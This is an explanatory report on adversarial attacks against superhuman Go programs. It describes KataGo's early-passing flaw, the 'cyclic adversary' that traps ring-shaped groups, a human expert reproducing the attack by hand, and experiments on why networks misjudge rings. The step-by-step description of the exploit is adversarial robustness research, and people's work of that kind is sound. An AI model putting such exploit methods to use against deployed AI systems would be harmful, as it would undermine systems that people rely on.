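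Much simpler opponents can cause the same failure. Wang and colleagues wrote a program that plays random moves around the edge of the board and passes whenever that would win. It beat Latest without search in 45% of the games in which KataGo played Black. The first checkpoint in the first curriculum lost every game to this program and to another that placed stones entirely at random. Such programs mostly win because of the points White receives for moving second, and they almost never win as Black. The trained adversary wins with either colour, often by more than 50 points.

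### The dispute over the scoring rules

When the team first published the passing attack, Go players objected that KataGo had not really lost. In the LessWrong discussion *adversarial policies beat professional level go ais*, several commenters pointed out that KataGo would win easily under the convention humans use for dead stones. On this view, the attack exploited a scoring rule that is convenient for computers. One commenter counted the result in KataGo's favour, because its developers had built it for human users and it had passed where a human would.

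A member of the team replied that the adversary had played under a modified version of the Tromp-Taylor rules that KataGo itself had trained on. These rules remove enemy stones from a player's area before counting only if the opponent could not capture the player's surrounding groups even with unlimited moves in a row. In the example games, KataGo's groups did not meet this standard, so the adversary's stray stones stayed on the board. According to the team member, KataGo would have lost these games under every form of area scoring it had ever supported.

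KataGo's network receives the current rules as part of its input, so in principle it can adapt its play to them. KataGo's developer, David Wu, estimated that a few per cent of its training data used the modified Tromp-Taylor rules, or 10% to 20% counting near-identical variants. Wang and colleagues describe this as the largest share of any rule set. They had switched off an optional setting that makes KataGo pass sooner as a courtesy to human opponents.

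One commenter accepted most of this but doubted that it mattered. The commenter argued that KataGo had trained under rules that could have taught it the danger, but that the relevant positions may have been too rare in self-play for the network to have much chance to learn. A very small search makes up for this, since KataGo only has to check what happens if both players pass. The commenter compared the network to a tired driver on a road strewn with realistic dummies of children, where one in a thousand is a real child. An alert driver would start checking, and few people would change how driving is taught because of such a road.

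The team has the better case on the rules, because KataGo lost under the rules it was set to play by and had trained under. The doubts about the attack's importance are harder to answer. The recursive version of the adversary won 88% of games when KataGo used 8 visits, but only 8% at 16 visits, and from 32 visits upwards the adversary could not exploit KataGo at all. The team estimates that KataGo needs about 128 visits to be superhuman, so the passing attack never beat a superhuman player. The attack revealed a real gap in the network's judgement, but almost any practical use of KataGo would hide it.

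### A hand-written rule against early passing

The team then changed KataGo's code so that it could pass only when it had no legal moves left outside its own provably safe territory. They also prevented it from playing inside that territory, since it might otherwise have to fill in its own safe points and lose them.

With this rule, KataGo won all 1,600 games against the first adversary, which confirms that passing had caused its losses. The rule barely affected its ordinary play. The patched version won 456 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one when neither searched, and 461 of 1,000 when both used 2,048 visits.

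The patch created a new weakness in positions called seki, where opposing groups share their last liberties and whichever side plays there first loses its stones. Both players should leave a seki alone, but a program that may not pass sometimes has to play there. The paper shows a finished game that unpatched KataGo wins by 8.5 points by passing, while the patched version has to play into the seki and loses by 25.5. In a side experiment, an adversary that started from the weights of an early KataGo checkpoint learned to set up such positions repeatedly. It beat the patched program but lost to the original.

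An adversary trained on the patched program may therefore be exploiting the patch, and its results need checking against KataGo without it.

### The cyclic adversary

The team repeated the attack on patched KataGo, again starting from random weights, and produced what they call the cyclic adversary. It lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the whole group. The adversary used 600 visits per move in all the games below.

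| KataGo's visits per move | Passing rule | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| No search | Original | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Original | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Original | 50 | 72% |

The adversary did slightly better against the original program than against the patched one it had trained on, so it was not exploiting the patch. A later commenter in the LessWrong discussion thought the new attack answered the complaint about winning on a technicality, and found it interesting that such a good network makes such severe errors.

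The last two rows are less certain than the others because they rest on only 50 games each. Their 95% confidence intervals run from about 69% to 91% at one million visits and from about 58% to 84% at ten million. The drop between those two rows could be chance, but the drop from 97.3% is too large for that, so a very large search does help KataGo somewhat. This is far more search than anyone would normally use, since a single move at ten million visits takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. To finish the games in reasonable time, the team split the search across 1,024 parallel threads, which tends to make KataGo a little weaker than the same number of visits on a single thread.

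The games tend to be lopsided. In the sample games at 4,096 visits on the team's page about this attack, also titled *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary won most by more than 100 points and lost two by 155.5 and 231.5. Wang and colleagues explain that the adversary either captures a huge group or loses after giving away nearly the whole board in the attempt.

Training took about 2,223 V100 days, or 14% of the compute used to train Latest, but only about a million games, less than 2% of the number KataGo played. The share of compute was higher because games late in the curriculum were slow, with the victim searching up to 131,072 positions before every move. An attacker could have stopped much sooner, since a version saved after 4.7% of KataGo's compute already won 65% of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits, and one saved after 7.6% won 94%.

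These percentages depend on an estimate of KataGo's own training cost. Its developers had documented 6,730 V100 days for the run up to an earlier network. Volunteers' computers did the rest, and nobody had recorded that total. Wang and colleagues scaled the known figure up by the amount of training data:

$$6{,}730\times\frac{2{,}898{,}845{,}681}{1{,}229{,}425{,}124}\approx 15{,}881 .$$

This assumes that the later data took at least as much compute per item as the earlier data, which is likely because the volunteers ran larger networks with more search. If so, the true total is higher and the attack's share is below 14%. The main uncertainty is how often KataGo could reuse stored evaluations instead of recomputing them, since the later data might then have taken less compute than it appears.

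The figures also apply to only one generation of KataGo networks. KataGo's developers have since trained it on positions from the attack, which stopped this adversary until the researchers trained the adversary further.

### Which settings are superhuman?

KataGo's strength depends on how much it searches, and no one had played a match between Latest and top professionals at each setting. Wang and colleagues therefore built up their Elo estimates through a chain of other programs. A player rated $d$ Elo points above an opponent should score

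$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

of the available points, so a lead of 400 corresponds to winning about 91% of games. The chain begins at ELF OpenGo and uses the scale of a public ranking of professionals, in which the best human stood at 3,845.

| Program | How the team placed it | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| ELF OpenGo, first version, 80,000 visits | Assumed to win at least 90% of games against the best human | 4,245 |
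| ELF OpenGo, final version, 80,000 visits | About 150 points stronger than the first version | 4,395 |
| Original KataGo network, 80,000 visits | Slightly stronger than the final ELF OpenGo when both used 1,600 visits | 4,395 |
| Original KataGo network, 1,600 visits | 834 points weaker, by extrapolation from games between KataGo networks | 3,561 |
| Latest, no search | 823 points weaker, having won 27 of 3,200 games | 2,738 |
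| Latest, 8 visits | 325 points stronger than with no search | 3,063 |
| Latest, 512 visits | 1,762 points stronger than with no search | 4,500 |

On this scale, Latest without search plays like a weak professional, and with 8 visits it would rank among the world's top 500 players. It passes the best human at around 128 visits, so the tests of the cyclic adversary at 4,096 visits and above are well inside the superhuman range.

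The starting assumption is generous, because ELF OpenGo's 20 wins in 20 games against professionals are statistically compatible with a true win rate as low as 83%, and only two of its four opponents ranked in the world's top five. But a win rate of 83% would lower every rating in the table by only about 120 points, and Latest with 512 visits would still be more than 500 points above the best human. The long extrapolations could introduce a bigger error, because they assume that extra search adds strength at a constant rate.

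Rankings on the KGS server provide a second check on KataGo without search. Three accounts there ran a slightly older network with no search and ranked 31st, 32nd and 35th on the site, among players in Europe's top 100. Wang and colleagues advise caution with this comparison too. People play less seriously online than in tournaments, and some may be getting help from a program. They can also play the same bot repeatedly until they find its weaknesses, which amounts to a small adversarial attack carried out by hand.

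### A parallel attack on AlphaZero

While Wang and colleagues were attacking KataGo, Timbers and colleagues independently used almost the same method against a replica of AlphaZero, whose training style KataGo follows. Their attacker also used tree search and drew the victim's moves from the victim's policy head, although the victim searched with 800 visits in the actual games.

The researchers first trained the attacker directly against the full-strength victim, and it won only about 20% of games against one version of AlphaZero and 40% against another. They then added a curriculum in which the victim's search grew from 1 visit to 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800. The attacker kept its network from one stage to the next, and its win rate rose to around 90%. Wang and colleagues read separate figures from the published graph, 90% against the victim without search and 65% against the victim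 with 800 visits.

The comparison between the two versions of AlphaZero shows that the stronger of two similar programs can be easier to exploit. One version's value head learned from the final results of games, and the other's learned from a target based on estimates 25 steps later. The version that learned from final results won only 23% of its games against the other, but it lost to the attacker half as often.

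Timbers and colleagues varied only how much their victim searched, whereas Wang and colleagues also began with earlier and weaker networks. The two studies differ more in how certain it is that the victim was superhuman. Wang and colleagues tried to rate the AlphaZero replica at 800 visits by linking it to human players in several ways, with conflicting results. A comparison through GNU Go, an old and weak program, places it around the world's top 300. Comparisons through Pachi, a stronger amateur-level program, place it anywhere from the top 100 to just below the best human. A comparison through the version of AlphaGo that defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 makes it slightly stronger than Lee. The replica is proprietary, so the team could not play it against KataGo to settle the question.

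## How does the circular-group attack work on the board, and who can use it?

The cyclic adversary beats KataGo by trapping a closed ring of KataGo's stones, called a cyclic group. KataGo forms the ring around a few of the adversary's stones that look dead, and the adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. Capturing the ring usually decides the game.

Such a ring is normally in no danger, because its owner can capture the stones in the middle and use the space to make two safe points. But capturing them takes several moves. When neither group has two safe points and neither can escape, they are in a race, and whichever loses its last liberty first comes off the board. Suppose the ring has six liberties and the stones inside it have four. KataGo wins this race comfortably if it starts at once. If it plays elsewhere three times while the adversary fills liberties, the ring has three left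 against four, and KataGo loses even if it moves next. (This count assumes that the two groups share no liberties. In real games they often do, which makes the race harder to judge.)

### One game, move by move

Wang and colleagues annotate a typical game between the adversary, playing White, and the patched version of KataGo, playing Black with 1,600 visits per move. The move numbers count both players' moves.

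The adversary plays badly from the start. Before move 10, KataGo's value head already gives KataGo a more than 90% chance of winning, and a strong human in the same position would also have a large advantage.

At move 20, the adversary starts building a small square group of four stones in one quarter of the board, which is dead by normal standards. Elsewhere the adversary stays close to the edges, mostly on the second and third lines, and KataGo comes to dominate the centre. Wang and colleagues suspect that this helps the attack later, because a program that is already strong in an area does not need to answer every move its opponent makes there.

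At move 74, the adversary begins to use its "dead" stones. Over more than a hundred moves, it surrounds the black stones in the top left and gets KataGo to connect them into a loop. The loop encloses the white stones and has no link to any other black group.

At move 189, KataGo can still save the loop and would then win by a huge margin, but it plays elsewhere. After that the loop cannot escape, and KataGo has no chance of making up the loss, although the game lasts another 109 moves.

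Before move 189, a beginner looking at the top left would have seen a large black group with white stones inside and outside it, and fewer empty points beside it as White kept playing there. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, judged that any human at KataGo's usual level would find the rescue trivial, and that someone who had played for only a few months might find it too. This is one expert's judgement and was not tested on beginners. TechSpot's *Human Go player thoroughly beats AI* also quotes him as saying that a human would find the loop "quite easy to spot". But in most games KataGo loses this way, its value head predicts a win with over 99% confidence until shortly before the capture, often until the last move before it.

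The attack can fail after the ring has formed. The team examined ten of the adversary's losses, and in each one the adversary had formed a ring, or a ring with one stone missing. In four, it could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn but let KataGo save it, in some cases because its search wrongly predicted that KataGo would not defend. In the other six, KataGo broke out by capturing some of the surrounding stones or by connecting to another group. Those moves do not show that KataGo had detected the threat, since a player with a large lead often makes the same moves to tidy up.

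Rings became the adversary's usual method about 270 million steps into its 545 million steps of training. At about 220 million steps, most of the large groups it captured were not rings. It surrounded them with many single stones that KataGo could have taken immediately, and KataGo often lost by filling one of its own last two liberties. This worked against KataGo without search but almost never against KataGo with 4,096 visits. It also became less effective against a very early KataGo network, which tends to make defensive moves when far ahead. Wang and colleagues compare that network to human beginners, who often defend because they cannot tell whether they need to, and so sometimes stop a threat they have not noticed.

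### A weak program and a strong human

Reports that an amateur beat KataGo can refer to either the adversary or Pelrine. The adversary is a program that beats KataGo but otherwise plays at a beginner's level. Pelrine, a strong human player, learned the attack from the program's games and carried it out himself.

Ranks on the KGS server run from 30 kyu for complete beginners up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to 9 dan, so an ordinary club player would be well above the adversary's 17 kyu. The novice who beat it by hand was Tony Wang, one of the paper's lead authors. *Human games*, a page of game records from FAR AI, the non-profit research group behind the attack, also lists his two wins against the earlier passing adversary, by 253.5 and 314.5 points. He beat the cyclic adversary by much smaller margins, so it seems to be the better Go player of the two, though still a poor one.

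### Playing the attack by hand

Pelrine studied the adversary's game records and then played without computer help. His main opponent was JBXKata005, a 9-dan KataGo-based bot that other people ran on KGS, where it was the strongest bot available at the time. He won 14 of 15 games. In the other game he captured the ring as planned, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. Fifteen games is a small sample, and the result is compatible with a true win rate of about 68%, but even that would be extraordinary against a program this strong.

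He also won when he gave the bot three, five and nine handicap stones, which are extra stones that the weaker side places before play begins. Wang and colleagues say that a human professional with nine extra stones would win virtually every game against any opponent.

Pelrine beat two programs at 100,000 visits per move, far above the level at which KataGo becomes superhuman. One was KataGo with a newer network that its developer, David Wu, had trained for a tournament and that FAR AI expected to be at least as strong as Latest. The other was Leela Zero, an independent open-source program. He also won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits.

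The annotated examples show how similar his games were:

| Opponent | Pelrine sets up the inner group | He has surrounded the ring | The bot resigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 100,000 visits | Move 36 | Move 122 | Move 210 |
| Leela Zero, 100,000 visits | Move 61 | Move 156 | Move 199 |
| JBXKata005, no handicap | Move 41 | Move 133 | Move 237 |
| JBXKata005, nine-stone handicap | Move 38 | Move 141 | Move 227 |

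Pelrine's encirclements were sometimes loose. In the handicap game, the encirclement at move 141 had numerous defects, and the bot could easily have made its group safe or captured important white stones. Against KataGo at 100,000 visits, Pelrine arranged the board so that KataGo's best option at move 95 also completed the ring. KataGo's mistake in that game was failing to defend the ring later, not forming it.

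*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an explainer on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes the method step by step. The player makes a small group with just enough space to live inside the computer's territory and lets the computer surround it, or starts from stones that are already dead. The player then loosely surrounds the computer's ring so that it can't connect to the rest of the board, and fills its liberties even if the race looks hopeless. The computer will often play elsewhere instead of fighting. Pelrine's one loss shows that a player must also keep enough territory on the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

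Ordinary players had begun to learn the attack from the published games. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*, a thread on the Online-Go forum, one player got KataGo to abandon a large group but still lost the game. Another reported beating KataGo at 50 playouts, well below the roughly 128 visits it needs to be superhuman. That win shows that people could learn the attack quickly, but not that an average player can beat KataGo at full strength.

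### How good a player is Pelrine?

Sources describe Pelrine's skill at Go differently. Wang and colleagues call him a "Go expert", while the team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, says "an amateur human player" can replicate the strategy. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023), the team's summary for general readers, also calls him an amateur. The Financial Times, which first reported his wins, placed him "one level below the top amateur ranking". Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* repeats this ranking in its text but calls him only a "human amateur" in its headline.

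These descriptions are compatible because an amateur in Go is anyone who is not a professional, and the best amateurs are very strong. The LessWrong explainer uses a database of American tournament players to put Pelrine at about amateur 6 dan when he was active, and compares this to an international master in chess. That fits the Financial Times description. Choi's Korean news report, *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI*, ranks him second among American amateurs, which looks like a misreading of the Financial Times's phrase.

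How much skill the attack requires is less clear. In an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *Man Beats Machine at Go in Human Victory over AI*, Pelrine said that the method was not very hard to learn and that an intermediate-level player could use it. The LessWrong explainer, however, says its readers probably could not beat KataGo themselves. RobertJasiek's Go forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* offers some support for Pelrine's view, as another member mentions there that a 5-kyu player, a middling amateur, had reported a success. But the link in that thread leads to the Online-Go thread, so this may well be the win at 50 playouts. The well-documented wins against strong settings come from a player far above average.

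### Other Go programs

Wang and colleagues tested whether the flaw was unique to KataGo by running the cyclic adversary against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo without training it further. Leela Zero searched up to 40,000 positions per move, and ELF OpenGo ran 80,000 rollouts, its equivalent measure of search. At these settings, both programs beat KataGo with 128 visits in most games, so the team expected them to be superhuman too.

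The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). These rates are imprecise because there were so few wins. The true rate could be from about 3% to 12% against Leela Zero and from about 1% to 8% against ELF OpenGo. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because its search still predicted replies as if its opponent were KataGo.

A commenter on the LessWrong explainer objected that these rates were too low to show a general weakness in Go programs, and that the attack revealed a problem with only one program. Tony Wang replied for the team that any wins by such a weak player were significant. Scoring 3.5% against the world's top-ranked human would correspond to an Elo rating of about 3,245, within the world's top 250. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo are presumably stronger than that human, so an adversary that won this often through general skill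 would have to be at least a top professional. But it had lost to Wang, who described himself as a weak amateur. He added that the adversary had captured a ring in the games it won. The commenter then withdrew the objection.

The reply establishes that both programs have the flaw, but not that the adversary is a serious practical threat to them, since it still loses more than 90% of its games. An experienced Go player in the LessWrong discussion of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* suggested that the success rate drops so far because the adversary has memorised particular sequences that get KataGo to form a ring, and these often fail against a program that plays differently. Pelrine's results fit this explanation, because a person who understands the attack can adjust the moves that lead up to it. He won six of nine games against Leela Zero, although it had a smaller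 search budget than when it played the adversary.

Wu had evidence of the shared flaw before the attack. In the *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* thread, he recalled that the problem with ring-shaped groups first came to light in about 2020 or 2021, and that he then tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and, he thought, MiniGo. All of them misjudged such positions in the same way. There was still no reliable way to reach these positions from an empty board, the same limitation that Lan and colleagues had with their altered boards.

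A video showed two strong Chinese programs, Golaxy and Fine Art, misjudging test positions with rings, but Wang noted that this did not prove anyone could steer them into such positions in a game. Wang and colleagues later reported that other people had used the attack to beat Fine Art, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and Sai. These individual wins show that the attack can work on each program, but not how often it would.

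It is less certain whether the AlphaZero replica that Timbers and colleagues attacked has the same flaw. Gleave, McLean and colleagues treat the two attacks as distinct exploits and take this as strong evidence that AlphaZero-style training is vulnerable in general. A participant in the LessWrong discussion asked how they knew the exploits were distinct, because Timbers and colleagues barely describe how their attacker wins at Go. If that attacker also wins by capturing circular groups, the two studies found the same weakness.

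### Is KataGo still superhuman?

After Pelrine's wins, people disagreed about whether to go on calling such programs superhuman. Part of the disagreement is about what the word measures. If $u_\nu(\pi_\alpha,\pi_\nu)$ is the program's expected payoff against an opponent who plays $\pi_\alpha$, and $D$ is a population of opponents, two quantities are relevant:

$$\text{average strength}=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\alpha\sim D}\bigl[u_\nu(\pi_\alpha,\pi_\nu)\bigr],\qquad \text{worst case}=\min_{\pi_\alpha}u_\nu(\pi_\alpha,\pi_\nu).$$

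A program can be judged by its average result against the opponents it is likely to meet, which Elo ratings estimate, or by its result against a best response, which is the basis of exploitability. Its average can improve without its result against a best response improving if the opponents that beat it are rare among those it is likely to meet. Before the attack was published, so few people knew how to trap a ring that they hardly affected KataGo's average.

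According to the title of the LessWrong explainer, no Go program is superhuman, because strong humans can beat the best ones. A critic replied that this was misleading because a computer had found the strategy, using a large fraction of the compute it took to train KataGo. The critic argued that if someone found a way to beat the chess champion Magnus Carlsen by querying a simulation of him millions of times, it would be doubtful whether the win was really theirs.

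The explainer's author replied that chess players routinely prepare with computers and nobody credits the machine with their wins. A person cannot memorise a whole tree of winning lines, so they have to turn the computer's discovery into a general idea they can apply to new positions, which is what people usually mean by learning a tactic. This reply is convincing about the result of a match. Pelrine chose every move himself, adapted the plan to different programs, and used no assistance during play. But the critic is right that his wins are weak evidence about how human and computer skill at Go compare in general, since no human is known to have found and used the attack before the adversary did.

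The people closest to the work now qualify the word "superhuman". In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (2024), Wu describes strong Go programs as "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases", and Adam Gleave, who leads FAR AI, says his team has started to use "typically superhuman". The team's usage has varied, though, and FAR AI's *Beyond the Board* (2024) calls Go programs both "supposedly superhuman" and "far superhuman" within two sentences.

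Wu's wording fits the evidence best. KataGo's results against strong programs still support a rating far above the best human's, and Pelrine's games don't suggest that a professional playing normally would beat it. But the claim that no human can beat it was false for the networks he faced, even with a nine-stone handicap. KataGo's developers have since trained it on ring positions, but Pelrine learned a later form of the attack, and *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that he beat a retrained version too.

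Even "not superhuman in the worst cases" implies a comparison with humans' worst cases, which nobody has made. The explainer's author doubted that Carlsen has any weakness that a generally poor player could exploit. That is probably right, but an attacker cannot practise for a million games against an unchanging human professional, and a professional who lost a large group this way would probably watch for the trap in the next game.

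## Why does such a strong player miss the danger?

KataGo loses its rings because its network rates them as safe until the capture is only a few moves away. KataGo's developer, David Wu, suspects that the network counts a ring's liberties more than once. Experiments confirm that the closed loop misleads the network, but they do not show that miscounting is the reason. Even if Wu is right, his explanation does not cover why training left the error in place or why a search of millions of positions often fails to catch it.

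### Counting the same liberties again

KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer updates its description of every point from the points immediately around it. Some layers also pool information from the whole board, but this summary does not show which stones are connected. The network presumably has to pass information along the stones, layer by layer, to work out how safe a long group is.

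Wang and colleagues report Wu's hypothesis that this information keeps going around a ring of stones. The network cannot detect when it has returned to stones it has already included, so it counts their liberties again each time around. It then rates the ring as very safe, whatever its real situation.

A toy calculation shows how this could happen. It only illustrates the hypothesis, and nobody has shown that KataGo computes anything like it. Take eight stones that form the smallest possible ring, around a single point, and number them in order. Let $\ell_i$ be the number of liberties next to stone $i$, and suppose that the ring has three liberties in all, each touching one stone. At every step, each stone adds its own liberties to the total that the previous stone held one step earlier:

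$$m_i(t+1)=\ell_i+m_{i-1}(t),\qquad m_i(0)=0.$$

If the eight stones stand in an open line instead, stone 1 has no predecessor, so the total at stone 8 reaches three and stays there. In the ring, stone 8 is the predecessor of stone 1, and the total never stops growing:

| Steps | Total at stone 8 in an open line | Total at stone 8 in a ring |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 3 |
| 16 | 3 | 6 |
| 24 | 3 | 9 |
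| 32 | 3 | 12 |

After 32 steps, a group with three liberties looks as if it has twelve. A player who believed it had twelve would see no reason to defend it.

The hypothesis needs some refinement because any solid square of four stones is also a small loop, and such squares are common in Go. If Wu is right, the network must have learned from experience to handle small loops, while large rings were too rare for it to learn to handle them.

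KataGo's input also includes liberty counts calculated by hand-written code, because Go networks sometimes overlooked captures one move away. These counts do not show whether a group can connect to safety or make two safe points several moves later. KataGo may therefore have the correct liberty count for the ring and still misestimate how safe the ring is.

At least one other kind of network also has trouble with liberties. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) describes a test of a language-based Go model on pairs of similar positions. In each pair, the same move leaves an enemy group with exactly one liberty in one position but not in the other. The model classified both positions correctly in only 14.6% of pairs. The paper suggests that the model may have difficulty identifying larger groups and tracking their liberties. But the test did not involve rings, so it only loosely supports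 Wu's hypothesis.

### Breaking the loop

If the loop itself misleads KataGo, then breaking the loop should change the evaluation even when nothing else of importance changes. Wang and colleagues tested this with pairs of nearly identical positions:

| Where the position comes from | Difference within the pair | Real status of the ring |
|---|---|---|
| Built by hand | Two neighbouring stones swap colours | Dead |
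| A game between one of the researchers and KataGo | One stone changes colour | Dead |
| Adapted from a game between the adversary and KataGo | One stone moves by one point | Alive |
| Control, derived from the same game | The latest move differs, but the ring is broken in both | Not applicable |

In every pair, the same player is winning on both boards and the best next moves are the same. In the second pair, the change affects the score by one point at most. But many versions of KataGo evaluate the boards in the first two pairs very differently, depending on whether the loop is closed. This is good evidence that the loop causes the misjudgement, because the other difficulties KataGo faces in these games, such as the adversary's odd opening moves, are the same on both boards.

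KataGo sometimes also misjudges a ring with one stone missing, which is harder to explain. Information could travel round such a ring only if the network already treated the two ends as connected, which it might do if it predicts that KataGo will fill the gap.

Wang and colleagues then compared the internal values of nine versions of KataGo on a ring position, without search. Latest was in the middle of the series, and the last two versions had also trained on ring positions. The network has roughly 40 main layers, each with 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. All nine versions produced similar numbers up to about layer 11. After that, the most recent version's numbers gradually diverged from Latest's, and from about layer 21 both ring-trained versions clearly differed from Latest.

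At layer 26, the difference between Latest and the most recent version was concentrated in two or three channels, where it covered the whole board. The same channels stood out when the researchers kept the network fixed and compared a closed ring with a broken one. The effect disappeared in the control pair and was weaker for the living ring, perhaps because that ring really was safe and there was less for the illusion to change.

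These measurements show where the error becomes visible, but it may begin in an earlier layer. The network evaluates the two boards very differently, so its activations must diverge somewhere before the output. A channel that differs across the whole board may only be passing on a result that earlier layers computed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the versions trained on rings start to diverge before layer 26.

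A more direct test would be to alter those channels during a calculation and see whether KataGo's evaluation became correct. Wang and colleagues suggest such interventions but do not report any. They also did not measure whether the network represents an inflated liberty count. Any mechanism that makes closed loops look safe would produce the same results.

### Is the convolutional network to blame?

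Wu has also suggested that convolutional networks learn a local rule for deciding whether a group is alive, and that this rule fails on larger groups. The idea is plausible because all the programs known to share the flaw are thought to use convolutional networks. These networks also have trouble with ladders, a beginner's tactic in which one player chases a group diagonally across the board. Whether a ladder works can depend on a stone in the opposite corner. KataGo handles ladders well only because Wu wrote separate code that solves them and passes the result to the network.

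Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by replacing the convolutional layers with a vision transformer. It divides the board into small patches, here two points by two, and every patch can exchange information with every other patch in each layer, so information about a ring no longer has to travel from stone to stone. They trained the new program only on its own self-play games, so it could not have copied the flaw from games played by a convolutional program.

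Training took 563 V100 days and produced a very strong player. Its estimated rating is 3,863 with 32,768 visits per move and 3,974 with 65,536, while the highest rating any human has held is 3,877. It reached ninth place on the KGS server with settings that made it faster but slightly weaker. It also won two of three games against professionals, beating Yilun Yang and splitting two games with Ryan Li. Those games support the estimate that it plays at about the level of the best humans, but three are too few to show that it is superhuman.

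The original cyclic adversary, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. It still won by capturing rings, although its games tended to fill the board more densely. Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand at 65,536 visits. According to the team's web page *Vision transformer*, by move 56 he had set up a square group to serve as the inside of the ring. He then gradually surrounded the ring from outside, and after move 208 the transformer could no longer save it.

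Attacking the transformer took a further 409 V100 days of training, somewhat less than training the transformer itself. Including its earlier training to beat KataGo, the adversary's total training compute was more than four times the transformer's. The high win rate is therefore weak evidence that an attack needs little effort. How the adversary won is more informative, because a different architecture lost to the same trap.

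As a control, Tseng and colleagues also trained a small convolutional network with the same recipe. The adversary that had trained against the transformer easily beat this network too, so it was not relying on a weakness peculiar to transformers. At equal playing strength, the transformer seemed slightly less vulnerable to the original adversary than the control was.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that adding a few more layers to the transformer would probably not help, though they do not rule out that a much deeper transformer or some other design would. The transformer had only 16 layers, which may be too few to analyse a ring that stretches across the board. If that were the problem, it should do much better on small boards, where rings are shorter. But it was still highly vulnerable on 13-by-13 boards, and the researchers built an 11-by-11 position with a ring that it misjudged at 512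 visits. For comparison, the smallest board on which the original adversary beat KataGo was 12 by 12.

The experiment shows that a program can have the flaw without convolutional layers in the main body of its network. Architecture could still matter. The transformer kept KataGo's input features and output layers, which could contribute to the flaw, and convolution could make it worse.

There is some evidence that adding transformer layers to a convolutional network helps. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared a purely convolutional network with one that mixed the two kinds of layer. Both had ten blocks and trained on the same games. On ring positions, the mixed network's mean squared error was 1.07, compared with 2.58 for the convolutional one. Over 24 of the cyclic adversary's games, the adversary's "attack probability"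 was 70% with the convolutional network and 24% with the mixed one. The mixed network also judged ladders correctly 80% of the time, compared with 59% for the convolutional one.

These tests used games from an adversary trained against KataGo. Tseng and colleagues' transformer also looked fairly safe against that adversary, until further training raised the adversary's win rate from 2.5% to 78%. The mixed network might be just as vulnerable to an opponent trained specifically to beat it.

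### What self-play leaves out

With convolution no longer a sufficient explanation, Tseng and colleagues call self-play "a likely remaining candidate". The proofs that self-play approaches perfect play cover only idealised versions. In one of the oldest, called fictitious play, each new policy is a best response to the average of all earlier ones:

$$\pi_{t+1}\in\arg\max_{\pi}\,u(\pi,\bar\pi_t),\qquad \bar\pi_t=\text{the average of }\pi_1,\dots,\pi_t .$$

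Here $u$ is the new player's expected payoff. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average policy approaches perfect play. If the earlier players misjudged rings, a best response to them would exploit that mistake, and later players would have to learn to defend against it.

KataGo improves through a search that relies on its own network, playing an opponent that uses the same network, and no step in its training finds a best response. Suppose one copy of KataGo forms a ring during self-play. The other copy also rates the ring as safe, so it doesn't play the dozens of moves needed to surround it. The ring survives, and the value head is trained on one more game in which a ring caused no trouble. Tseng and colleagues suggest that an opponent with identical strength and reasoning discourages exploration in this way and leaves the program with a rule for judging groups that fails on rings, but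 they did not test this explanation separately.

KataGo's training includes some deliberate variety. According to *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026), KataGo starts some games after several random moves drawn from its own policy head, and others from slightly altered positions from earlier games. These positions remain close to what KataGo already plays. The adversary needs over a hundred moves to surround a ring, so a few random moves are unlikely to produce a ring that is in danger.

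The same paper describes Go-Exploit, a method by Trudeau and Bowling that starts self-play games from stored positions the program has visited in its games or examined in its search. Go-Exploit learned faster and became stronger than AlphaZero in Connect Four and 9-by-9 Go. We don't know whether it would help with rings, since the known ring attacks succeed only on larger boards.

One of the transformer's games against professionals supports the idea that self-play misses rare positions. Ryan Li won his first game after playing the "flying dagger", a notoriously complicated corner opening. Early versions of KataGo had also played it badly, and Wu corrected the problem by adding positions from the sequence to the training games. Tseng and colleagues did not have those positions, and their transformer seems to have developed the same weakness. Li agreed to avoid the sequence in the second game,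 and the transformer won. This is only one loss, but it suggests that two different kinds of network can develop the same weakness from the same kind of training.

Self-play cannot be the whole explanation, however. Ju and colleagues trained their full-size Go networks on a million games between strong human players, without self-play, and the convolutional one still misjudged rings badly. The problem may be that both kinds of training include too few examples, because large rings in danger are rare in human games as well. A network trained on few games in which a ring is captured is unlikely to learn that rings differ from other large groups.

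### Does strong play become transitive?

Before the attack on KataGo, researchers had a theoretical reason to expect self-play to work well in Go. In a non-transitive game like rock-paper-scissors, self-play can cycle through the same strategies. According to Wang and colleagues, Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that real games such as Go become increasingly transitive as players improve. They compared these games to a spinning top, with height representing skill and width the room for cycles among players of similar skill. The top is narrow at its upper end, so few opponents should be able to beat a very strong player without being stronger overall.

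The cycle of adversary, KataGo and novice contradicts this picture if one takes it to cover every possible opponent.

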